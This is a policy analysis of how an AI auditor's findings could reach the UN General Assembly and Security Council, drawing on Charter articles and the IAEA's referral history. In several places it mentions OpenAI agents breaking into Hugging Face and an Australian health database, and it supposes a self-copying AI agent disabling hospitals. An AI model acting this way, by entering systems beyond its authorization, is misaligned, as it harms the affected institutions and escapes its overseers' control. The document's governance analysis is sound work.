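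That is a good reason for the Panel's restraint, and it is also a reason not to make the Panel an auditor. A finding that a company had broken a rule would probably anger its government at least as much as a policy recommendation would. If the same 40 people had to make such findings, governments might start choosing them for loyalty, and the scientific reports could get worse too.

### The Global Dialogue

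The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet there for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is allowed to deal with military AI, so the Dialogue could not properly take up a finding about autonomous weapons.

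Security is a small part of the Dialogue's agenda. The resolution sets seven topics, and only one is safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others include human rights, open-source software and the shortage of AI skills and computing power in poorer countries. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides between and within countries.

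The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 4,000 people took part and the organizers received over 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. When a reporter asked about concrete results, the co-chairs pointed to the summary they would write and a voluntary online hub for AI partnerships. Next year's co-chairs have the harder task of holding consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation.

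The Dialogue's schedule is also poorly suited to emergencies. Hugging Face announced its intrusion nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, and the second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*. Between Dialogues, the Panel can issue a brief at any time, as it did in September, and its co-chairs can speak to the Assembly. But neither a brief nor a speech obliges governments to discuss the Panel's findings, let alone decide anything.

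### The Assembly's work on military AI and cyberattacks

The Assembly deals with military AI separately. In December 2024, it adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI presents for peace and security. He published them in a 2025 report (A/80/78), together with views from international organizations, civil society and others. In its resolutions on the subject, the Assembly treats international law as applying throughout the life of a military AI system, from development to use.

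This gives the Assembly a record of what governments say they think, which may not be what they actually think, but not of what weapons they have. A government can describe its human control over targeting however it likes, because no one will inspect its armed forces to check.

The Assembly has discussed cyberattacks for much longer. Russia introduced the first resolution on information security in 1998, and a series of expert groups and working groups followed. States agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, is taking over from the last working group, which finished in July 2025. The Assembly's process has also produced a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. By January 2026, 121 states had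 named someone, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent research organization that follows the Council's work.

The directory could be useful if an AI agent in one country broke into a hospital's computers in another, since the two governments would at least know whom to call. The norms fit such a case less well, because they concern what states do or knowingly allow. In July, no human directed the agents' individual steps. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took days to connect them to the break-in, so the American government could hardly have knowingly allowed it.

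### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council has no agenda item on AI and no regular reports on it. Meetings therefore depend on individual members, particularly the one holding the presidency, which changes every month. Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings on technology in general between late 2016 and the end of 2025. Nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings, which are informal gatherings that members organize outside the Council's official program. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece held another on AI in April 2025.

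The main official meetings, and one informal dialogue, were these:

| Date | Presidency | Subject | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2023 | United Kingdom | AI, for the first time | Guterres supported a new UN entity; no agreed text |
| October 21, 2024 | Switzerland | Scientific developments | An agreed statement calling for more systematic attention |
| December 19, 2024 | United States | AI | Guterres repeated his support for monitoring; no agreed text |
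| September 24, 2025 | South Korea | AI, including military uses | Russia questioned how the subject fits the Council's mandate; no agreed text |
| September 2, 2026 | France | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts | An informal exchange |
| September 23, 2026 | France | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI | Four briefers' proposals, mainly on reporting incidents |
| November 24, 2026 | Latvia | AI risks | Guterres asked for common methods of evaluation and verification |

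The Security Council's October 2024 presidential statement matters most for a future auditor, though it came from a meeting about science in general. All 15 members must agree to such a statement, so China, Russia and the United States all accepted that scientific and technological developments deserve more systematic attention where they affect peace and security. But the statement created no body or schedule for this, and two years later the Council was still meeting on AI whenever its president chose to.

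The president also has a large say in which outside experts speak. People from AI companies have been prominent among them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the first meeting, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke in December 2024. University researchers have spoken too, including Bengio in September 2025, before he joined the Scientific Panel. The Council has no technical staff of its own to check a company's account of its products or tell diplomats which questions to ask.

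### September 23, 2026

The French meeting in September was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. These risks can arise in a private company's testing environment, without any armed conflict or hostile government. Previous meetings had dealt with AI in general, and much of the discussion was about weapons, disinformation and the UN's own use of AI. The informal dialogue three weeks earlier was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

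The Council had better evidence than before. The Panel had published an unedited version of its brief two days earlier because world leaders were gathering in New York for the Assembly, so Council members could read an independent account of a real incident before they heard from the companies. The Panel had also suggested that AI safety might no longer be a job for companies alone and could be becoming a question of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders. Collective security is the Council's responsibility, so this was a more direct argument for its involvement than anything in the July report.

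Under resolution 79/325, the Panel reports to the Dialogue and updates the Assembly, but it has no formal channel to the Security Council. Bengio addressed the Council by invitation. He was presumably speaking for himself when he called for the licensing of frontier AI, since the Panel may not prescribe policy.

The other three speakers ran companies. Between them, Altman and Delangue could draw on most of the records of the July break-in, while the diplomats had no such access. The diplomats could ask Altman how OpenAI had changed its safeguards, for example, but they had no inspector to check his answer.

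That same day, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had entered its health database, which showed how incomplete the available evidence was. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its brief mentions the intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face but not the Australian one. The Panel had warned that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. An auditor with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the Australian case earlier, but only if its mandate had covered more than the Hugging Face break-in.

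The meeting put loss of control on the Council's agenda for a day and let four well-informed people ask for better reporting, but it did not give the Council a way to follow up.

### Two studies of the Council's readiness

Two research organizations examined these weaknesses in 2026. Security Council Report published its study in March, before the Hugging Face break-in. The study covered cyber threats and other technologies as well as AI. The organization concluded that the Council needed to deal with technology more systematically, work alongside the Assembly's existing processes, and anticipate dangers. It argued that some risks may become fully visible only after a technology is in wide use, when they are harder to contain.

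Its main proposal is an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. The word "expert" may mislead outsiders, since the members of such groups are usually diplomats who handle the subject for their governments. They would meet regularly and bring technology into the Council's discussions of particular countries and themes. It also suggested that:

- Council members make voluntary commitments to keep attention on the subject as presidencies change;
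- UN officials keep a record of the language on technology that the Council has already agreed;
- members use existing procedures to raise serious cyber incidents when a formal discussion is difficult;
- governments, companies and researchers form a working group to share information and analysis.

These steps are modest, and some could go ahead without all five permanent members. They would improve the Council's institutional memory and might get a warning to it sooner, but the people sharing information would still decide what to share.

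The Center on International Cooperation published its study in September and concentrated on AI. It identified five gaps:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out when an AI danger would count as a threat to the peace.
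5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

An audit body would help most with the first and third gaps. The fourth needs a political decision, which good evidence would make easier. The second and fifth are mainly about the Council's own habits, and an auditor could do little about them.

Because the Center sees no agreement among the permanent members on a new body, it recommends adapting what the Council already has. It calls for recurring AI briefings, routine coverage of AI in the analysis of individual conflicts, and more use of the Council's existing expert mechanisms to monitor violations that involve technology. The last of these comes closest to an audit, because experts would gather evidence for the Council. It would work best for AI in wars and sanctions cases the Council already follows. A dangerous model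 in a Californian laboratory would probably fall outside every existing mandate.

The Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulating it, and thinks the Council might find it easier to begin by using AI in conflict prevention and peace operations. This seems realistic, but the Council could use AI well in peacekeeping without learning more about the dangers of frontier models.

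Neither organization's main recommendations include an outside auditor that reports to the Council. This is not surprising, since both were asking what the Council could do with its present divisions. The expert group or recurring briefing they propose could still give an auditor somewhere to present its findings later.

### Which steps exist today

The Assembly has a limited version of the first of the three steps and part of the third. The Council has only improvised versions of those two steps. Neither body has anyone who can make a formal finding.

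| Step | General Assembly | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Partly: the Panel reviews published research and voluntary disclosures on civilian AI, and governments submit their views on military AI | Occasionally: invited speakers describe what they know |
| Reaching a finding | No: the Panel gives scientific conclusions but does not judge companies or states against a standard | No: nobody examines AI systems on the Council's behalf |
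| Referral | Partly: the Panel has regular access to the Assembly and the Dialogue, but only for its assessments | No regular route: a member must raise the matter or arrange a briefing |

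## By what legal routes could a report reach the two organs?

An auditor's findings could reach both organs without a change to the United Nations Charter. Sending a report is fairly easy. The Security Council may need nine votes to meet about it, and a binding decision requires nine votes and no veto.

### A government sends it

Under Article 35, any UN member state may bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction, to the attention of either organ. The state needs no permission and doesn't have to be a member of the Council. States use this route to the Council more often than any other, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019).

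Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, a member state can bring to either organ any situation that "might lead to international friction." That threshold is low enough that Australia could have invoked the article over the OpenAI agent that got into its health statistics. Only states can use Article 35, so an auditor would have to find a government willing to attach the findings to a letter.

Governments already write such letters about cyberattacks, and one letter can serve both organs. For example, a September 2025 letter from Moldova accusing Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation during Moldova's parliamentary elections carries both an Assembly and a Council document number.

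What happens next varies a good deal. Security Council Report describes two cases:

- *Georgia* wrote in February 2020 about a cyberattack on its government, courts and media, but did not formally ask for a meeting. Council members discussed the attack behind closed doors, without a formal outcome. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia replied that nobody had produced any evidence.
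- *Lebanon* wrote on September 19, 2024, that cyber operations had detonated communication devices and killed civilians. It asked for an emergency meeting, and the Council held a formal one the next day.

Georgia is the case where an auditor would have helped, because an independent finding would have made Russia's answer harder to believe, even if it might not have changed that answer.

The drawback of Article 35 is that the report arrives as one government's accusation, at a time that suits that government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI that far surpasses humans, has the same weakness. It lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps open to a state with credible evidence of a forbidden project, so the state making the accusation would also be the one bringing it to the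 Council.

### The Secretary-General raises it

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The matter need not be a dispute between states, so the article suits an AI danger that no government intended. He does not need a vote to raise it.

Secretaries-General have seldom invoked Article 99 explicitly. Guterres did so over Gaza on December 6, 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution. Invoking the article gets a subject heard quickly but does not make the Council more willing to act.

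The Secretary-General could also help produce a report by appointing auditors. Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI himself, and his successor could appoint a few auditors in the same way, although they could enter a laboratory only with its owners' permission. How boldly the successor would use this power is uncertain. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so a candidate who promised to investigate American or Chinese AI companies would risk being blocked.

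### The Assembly alerts the Council

Under Article 11, the Assembly may call the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger international peace and security. If a security question before the Assembly requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council. A report sent this way would go first to the Assembly and then to the Council, which would find a warning from well over a hundred governments harder to ignore than a letter from one.

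General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and no state has a veto. The Assembly can reach that majority on AI. It adopted its December 2024 resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five states abstaining, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But that resolution required little of anyone, and one that named a country or a company would probably lose many of those votes.

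### One of the organs creates a body that reports to it

Both organs may set up whatever subsidiary bodies they need, the Assembly under Article 22 and the Council under Article 29.

The Assembly could create an audit body by a simple majority, or by a two-thirds majority if it treated the decision as a budgetary or security question. World leaders agreed to create the Scientific Panel in September 2024, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the resolution that set its terms to August 2025. The Panel's first report came out in July 2026, just over 21 months after the leaders' decision. An audit body would probably take longer, since states would also have to agree on a standard and access.

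The main weakness here is access, because the Assembly cannot order a government to admit anyone. Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters that are "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government could argue that safety rules for a laboratory on its own soil are a domestic matter. The article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains the Council's binding powers, but only the Council can take those measures.

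A Council body could therefore have much stronger powers, and it could work fairly quickly once it existed. In December 2013 the Council asked for an inquiry into abuses in the Central African Republic. The Council received a preliminary report in June 2014 and a final one by the end of that year.

UN members have long disagreed about whether a permanent member can veto the creation of such a body. If the decision is procedural, any nine votes are enough. In 1949 the Assembly recommended that the Council treat the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural, but the Council never acted on this.

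Precedents differ on whether creating a fact-finding subcommittee is a procedural decision, which permanent members of the Security Council can't veto. In May 1948, the Soviet Union blocked a subcommittee that would have heard evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. It first vetoed the claim that the matter was procedural, then vetoed the proposal itself. In September 1959, after Laos asked for help, the Council voted 10 to 1 that creating a fact-finding subcommittee was procedural, and its president agreed. Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia were appointed to the subcommittee. The Soviet representative called the decision illegal, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

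The Laos subcommittee mainly had to examine statements, receive documents and make whatever inquiries it found necessary. On that model, a group that collected companies' disclosures about AI might pass as procedural, but inspectors with a right to enter data centers almost certainly would not. In 1945 the powers that sponsored the Charter argued that they should have a veto over investigations because an investigation could begin a chain of events leading to enforcement. In recent decades the Council has generally created its investigators through ordinary resolutions, which a permanent member can veto.

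### A separate agency reports under its own treaty

States could also create an AI agency by treaty and connect it to the UN. Article 57 covers "specialized agencies" with wide responsibilities in economic, social, health and related fields, such as the World Health Organization. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states, negotiates the terms of an agency's relationship with the UN, and the Assembly approves them. The Charter also allows the UN to start negotiations to create a new agency.

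This arrangement would suit an agency for AI standards better than one for AI security threats. A specialized agency normally reports to the Economic and Social Council, which may pass information on to the Security Council, so a warning could go through two sets of diplomats before it reached the people who can act. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates have more direct access to the UN's main organs through their founding treaties and separate agreements with the UN. An agency for AI security threats would do well to seek similar access.

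No permanent member can veto a treaty among other states, but each can decline to join, and the treaty may then not bind companies on its territory. The process is also slow. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for over a decade, and it entered into force more than four years after they began to sign it. The nuclear agency was set up faster, beginning work in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

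| Route | Who could start it for AI? | What majority? | Does a veto apply? | How long might it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from a government (Article 35) | Any UN member state | None to send it | No | Days |
| Secretary-General (Article 99) | The Secretary-General alone | None | No | Days |
| Alert from the Assembly (Article 11) | Any member state, by proposing a resolution | Probably two-thirds | No | Weeks to months |
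| Assembly body (Article 22) | Any member state, by proposing a resolution | Simple, or two-thirds for budget or security questions | No | About two years to a first report, perhaps more |
| Council body (Article 29) | Any Council member, by proposing a resolution | Nine of 15 | Disputed in law; usually yes in practice | Six months to a year, once the Council agrees |
| Separate agency (Articles 57 and 63, or its own agreement) | States that negotiate and ratify a treaty | Whatever the treaty requires, then Assembly approval | No, but any state can stay out | Probably four years or more |

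The quick routes are ways to pass on a report that somebody else has written. An auditor could use them in its first years, while states argued about a permanent arrangement.

### On arrival

A letter to the Council's president, with its annexes, normally becomes an official document if the sender asks for this. All the members can then read it, but they don't have to meet about it just because it was circulated. The *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946) require the president to call a meeting when any Council member requests one, or when someone brings a dispute or situation to the Council's attention. A president might treat a letter as information only, as Georgia's case suggests, so the sender is safer if a friendly Council member will request a meeting.

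The Security Council begins each formal meeting by adopting the agenda. If a member objects, the Council votes. The agenda needs nine votes to pass, and permanent members cannot veto it. Sievers and Daws's *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* lists 32 procedural votes up to August 2025, including 19 on the agenda. In five of those 19, the agenda failed and the meeting did not go ahead.

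A Council meeting needs nine votes in favor, so abstentions can block it just as votes against it can. In March 2024, Russia wanted the Council to discuss NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Three members voted in favor, none voted against, and 12 abstained, so the discussion did not take place. Supporters of an AI report would need to secure support from nine governments beforehand. The United States and China could not block the meeting by themselves, but they could if they persuaded five other members to abstain.

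The Council can also refuse to hear a person. In 2018, a proposal to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria got eight votes, one too few to pass. He spoke the same day at an informal meeting, where no such vote is needed. In 2020, Russia proposed inviting a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate to speak on Syria, but only three members supported the invitation. Members evidently care less about a speaker's qualifications than about which side they expect the speech to help.

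AI auditors could easily face an objection raised in another case in 2018. Nine Security Council members wanted to hear the head of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar. Bolivia, China, Equatorial Guinea and Russia objected in writing that this would erode the mandates of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. The invitation passed with nine votes, the minimum needed. Some Security Council members already prefer the Assembly and specialized forums for AI, so an auditor who reported mainly to the Assembly should expect the same argument.

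A dispute over sanctions on Iran in March 2026 showed that the Security Council can hold a meeting on a committee's report even when the report itself has been blocked. China and Russia deny that the Council's committee on those sanctions still legally exists. The committee's report needed consensus among the same 15 governments that sit on the Council, and China and Russia blocked it some days before the meeting. They also voted against the meeting's agenda but lost, with 11 members in favor and two abstaining, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes. Russia later demanded another vote on whether to hear from the committee, while Colombia was president, according to a United Nations transcript.

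AI auditors should therefore send their findings in their own name. If a committee of diplomats had to approve them first, the United States or China would gain a veto at a stage where the Charter gives them none.

Reaching the Assembly is simpler. It can add an urgent item to its agenda by a simple majority, and a body it has created usually has a regular place on that agenda. But the agenda is so full that the Assembly can debate a report and pass a polite resolution on it without many ministers noticing.

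### When the Council is deadlocked

Under Article 12, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a matter while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks it to.

In practice the article is a weaker obstacle than its wording suggests. It has never stopped the Assembly from discussing a matter, and UN lawyers have read "is exercising" to mean that the Council is dealing with the matter at that moment. In 2004, the International Court of Justice accepted that the two organs increasingly deal with the same matter in parallel, and found the practice consistent with the Charter. An AI finding that was on the Council's list but not under active consideration would probably not restrict the Assembly.

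The Assembly has also made two rules for dealing with vetoes.

The 1950 *Uniting for Peace* resolution applies when someone appears to have threatened or broken the peace and disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, in an emergency session if necessary. Nine Council members or a majority of UN member states can call such a session, and Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* confirms that the Council treats the call as procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it. On February 27, 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 11 Council members voted for an emergency session, which opened the next day. On March 2, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

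An AI finding could take the same path, but only if it were grave. Few governments would see a laboratory's poor record-keeping as a threat to the peace. Even a successful session could recommend, but not require, that states stop selling chips to a country or admit inspectors.

Resolution 76/262, which the Assembly adopted in April 2022, requires less. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must call a debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The country that cast the veto gets an early place on the list of speakers. It doesn't have to explain its veto, but other countries would notice if it stayed silent.

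The rule applies only when a permanent member actually casts a veto. Diplomats often drop a draft once a permanent member makes clear that it will vote against it, and no debate follows. A government that wanted the Assembly to take up an AI finding might therefore put a resolution to a Council vote knowing that it would be vetoed. Security Council Report calls this tactic "veto-baiting". It would produce a public debate within about two weeks, but it would annoy the permanent member whose cooperation the auditors would need next time.

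### Can there be a "threat to the peace" without an attacker?

Before the Council can use its binding powers, it must determine under Article 39 that a state has committed aggression, that someone has broken the peace, or that the peace is under threat. Aggression involves one state using force against another, and the Council had found a case of it only four times by 2019. A "threat to the peace" is much vaguer, and Article 39 doesn't mention states, weapons or intentions.

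The Council has applied the idea, or declined to, in several cases that resemble AI:

| Subject | Was there a hostile party? | What did the Council conclude? | Did it impose duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, resolution 1308 (2000) | No | The pandemic could put stability and security at risk if unchecked | No; it encouraged testing, counseling and training for peacekeepers |
| Terrorism, resolution 1373 (2001) | Yes, mostly private groups | Any act of international terrorism is a threat to peace and security | Yes; every state must criminalize terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets |
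| Weapons of mass destruction, resolution 1540 (2004) | Possibly, in the future | The spread of these weapons is a threat to peace and security | Yes; every state must have laws and controls to keep them from private groups |
| Ebola, resolution 2177 (2014) | No | The outbreak's unprecedented extent in Africa is a threat to peace and security | No; it called for aid and an end to travel restrictions |
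| Climate change, draft resolution (2021) | No | Nothing, because Russia vetoed the draft | No; the draft mainly asked for reports and better planning |

All 15 members of the Security Council agreed that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, even though a virus has no intentions and no government had released it. The Council could therefore legally reach the same conclusion about a self-copying AI agent that was disabling hospitals in several countries.

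The case against rests largely on what followed the word "threat" in that resolution. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII over Ebola or order anyone to act. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help, so the Council had no unwilling government to overrule, but an AI developer's home government might be very unwilling. The Council was also more cautious over COVID-19. Resolution 2532 called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is the UN Charter's wording for peaceful settlement, not Article 39's. The Council adopted it on July 1, 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, because China and the United States could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. A dispute between the same two governments could delay an AI resolution even if both thought the danger was real.

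Resolution 1540 is the better precedent for binding rules. The Council adopted it without waiting for a terrorist to use a nuclear or biological weapon, and didn't have to name an attacker because the duties applied to every state. It could do the same for AI by requiring all governments to make developers guard their most dangerous models. Part of that duty may already exist. Resolution 1540 requires states to control materials and technology related to these weapons, and defines those items partly by reference to national control lists. If a government listed a model that could help someone design a pathogen, the model would arguably fall under the resolution.

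The comparison has limits. Treaties had already banned biological and chemical weapons for the states that joined them, and hardly any government wanted terrorists to have them. Frontier models are commercial products that over a billion people use. Even in 2004, India and Pakistan were uneasy about the Security Council's 15 members legislating for every other country. An AI resolution would place most of its burden on the United States and China, while the burden of resolutions 1373 and 1540 fell largely on countries without a veto.

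A similar objection defeated the climate draft, which Ireland and Niger proposed in December 2021 and more than 110 states co-sponsored. The draft would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's conflict prevention and to report on them within two years. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it. Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a seat and the main subject is development. They could likewise argue that AI belongs in the Assembly, and Russia has already questioned what AI as a general theme has to do with the Council's mandate.

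Critics also object in principle that the phrase "threat to the peace" would no longer limit the Council if it covered any technology that might one day do great harm. The five permanent members would then have emergency powers over a large part of the world economy. Supporters can answer that a threat to the peace under the Charter depends on effects rather than means, and that the drafters deliberately left the judgment to the Council. Security Council Report describes these determinations as fundamentally political, so a court is unlikely to rule that the Council has misread the evidence on AI.

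The supporters have the stronger legal argument. The Council could start with mild measures under Article 40, which lets it call for provisional steps, such as keeping a model offline while auditors examine it, without prejudice to anyone's rights. Article 41 lets it order states to interrupt economic relations and "other means of communication", a phrase some lawyers read as covering digital networks.

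The hard part is getting nine votes and no veto, which depends partly on the kind of finding. A finding that a particular system is causing harm that spreads across borders, submitted with a request from the affected countries, would resemble the Ebola case. Evidence that private groups are trying to build weapons with stolen models would resemble the case for resolution 1540. A general finding that frontier AI endangers the world would be closer to the climate draft, however good the evidence.

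## How do nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors report violations to the UN?

The founding treaties of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) require them to report serious violations to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In each organization, inspectors gather the evidence and a committee of governments decides whether to refer the case to the UN. At the IAEA, this process has taken from two months to about eight years.

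### From the inspector to the Security Council

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate cite the IAEA. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, a finding should go through four steps:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. If the Board finds that a violation has occurred, it calls on the state to put it right at once.
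4. The Board reports the violation to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, reviewed every case up to that year and found that none had followed this path exactly. In practice, inspectors report to a deputy director general, who decides whether a case is credible enough to pursue. The Director General then usually tries to settle it quietly with the government before telling the Board. This avoids embarrassing the country over an honest mistake, or the agency if its inspectors are wrong.

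Officials must also repeatedly judge how serious a case is. In North Korea, the inspectors' first measurements differed from the country's declaration by 60 grams of nuclear material. The agency does not technically count a difference of less than 100 grams as a discrepancy, and its staff debated the matter at some length before telling the Director General.

The Board has discretion too. Under the Statute it "shall" report a violation, but under the safeguards agreements that most countries have signed, it "may" do so. Those agreements also let the Board report a country if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted, even without proof that any was. AI auditors would need a similar rule, because otherwise a company or government could avoid an adverse finding by keeping them out.

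IAEA members have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. Since 2003, the agency's staff have not felt obliged to use the word in their reports and have largely left it to the Board of Governors. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General at the time, preferred "breach" or "violation" to avoid prejudging the Board's decision. Australia's delegation objected that this let politics into what should have been a technical recommendation. Findlay defends the practice because it protects the staff's reputation for neutrality. The practice seems right for an undeclared enrichment plant, which any diplomat can recognize as a problem. It might work less well for an AI model's test results, which many governors could not interpret without the auditors' conclusion.

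### Annual reports and direct notice

The IAEA also reports on its activities to the General Assembly every year, whether or not any country has committed a violation. Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires this report. The Board prepares it and first submits it to the IAEA's General Conference, where all the member states meet. The Director General then presents it in New York.

The same article gives the agency a faster route to the Security Council. If the agency's work raises a question within the Council's competence, the agency must notify the Council. Findlay suggests that this route could apply when suspicions are strong but the evidence is not conclusive. It could also cover dangers that do not involve a violation, such as a breakdown of the inspection system.

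The Director General can report quickly when he does not need a Board vote. On June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, Rafael Grossi reported to the Board and the Security Council that the agency had learned of the attack, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

An AI body could divide its reporting the same way. It would use annual reports to keep all 193 governments informed, direct notices to warn of emergencies, and formal referrals to allege violations. If it could only make referrals, it would have to choose between making an accusation and staying silent.

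### The IAEA's referrals

By the end of 2026, the Board had reported six countries to the Security Council for violating their safeguards agreements, including Iran in two separate cases. Times in the table are counted from when the agency had evidence or a credible allegation, which was often years after the violation began. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Country | How the case began | Board's decision to report | Vote | Time taken | What the Council did |
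|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | First inspections after the Gulf War, May 1991 | July 1991 | 31–1–3 | Two months | It had already ordered Iraq to disarm, and condemned the violation in August |
| Romania | A new government's disclosure, April 1992 | June 1992 | No vote | Two months | Received the report for information |
| North Korea | First inspections, May–June 1992 | April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Ten months | Adopted a mild resolution in May 1993; imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test |
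| Libya | Its own announcement, December 2003 | March 2004 | No vote | Under three months | Welcomed Libya's disarmament |
| Iran | An opposition group's disclosure, 2002 | February 2006 | 27–3–5 | About three and a half years | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions in December |
| Syria | American intelligence, April 2008 | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Just over three years | Discussed it in private and took no action |
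| Iran | An investigation of undeclared sites, from 2018 | September 2026 | 23–3–8 | About eight years | Unlikely to act, because China and Russia opposed the referral |

The three quickest referrals involved governments that had admitted violations or lost a war. Iraq's referral was quick, but it is weak evidence that the system works, because inspectors had missed the country's weapons program before the war. The Council had also given the inspectors much stronger powers than they normally have, and it learned little from the referral. Iraq, then a member of the Board, cast the only vote against the referral.

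A referral can reward a state for honesty, as it did with Libya. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up his weapons programs. Libya wanted to be sure that no Security Council member would use a referral as a reason to attack it. The IAEA Board therefore found Libya in non-compliance but reported this to the Council for information only, and praised Libya's cooperation. Findlay points out that the Board cannot dictate what the Council does with such a report, but the Council's permanent members all sat on the Board and had presumably agreed to the arrangement.

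A similar option would be useful for AI, because a developer's government might report a serious breach more readily if it expected a mild referral in return. But a government might confess only when it thought the auditors were about to discover the breach anyway.

### Fast in Vienna, slow in New York

The agency dealt with North Korea fairly quickly. Its inspectors arrived in May 1992 and soon found that the plutonium they analyzed did not match the country's account. In February 1993, the United States showed the Board satellite images of a trench that ran from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. This was the first time the Board had seen such intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake.

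After North Korea refused a special inspection, the Board found it in non-compliance on April 1, and the Director General reported this to the Council five days later. China, which had voted against the finding, kept the Council from demanding that North Korea comply. The Council's resolution of May 11 only "called upon" it to do so. In November, the General Assembly voted 140 to 1, with nine abstentions, to urge North Korea to cooperate, but the inspectors still did not get the access they needed.

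The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in June 1994 and February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, less than a week after the country's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the first referral.

By contrast, the Board took more than three years to refer Iran's first case. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the Board held off while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. Their agreements with Iran in 2003 and 2004 both collapsed. In September 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not refer it. A Russian offer to enrich uranium for Iran delayed the referral again that November. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in early February 2006, in a resolution that avoided the word "non-compliance".

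The Council then moved relatively fast. It issued a statement in March, demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, and imposed binding sanctions in December. China and Russia voted for both the referral and the sanctions. The long delay in Vienna may have helped persuade them, since by 2006 Iran had rejected or abandoned several compromises. But the delay also gave Iran more than three years to develop its program.

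In Syria, the agency lost much of its evidence because of delays. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and the United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency that the building had been a nuclear reactor. When inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused to show them the debris and put off a second visit. In May 2011, the Director General reported that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board voted in June to refer the case to the Security Council, with China and Russia among the six members voting against. The Council discussed the case in a closed meeting in July but took no action.

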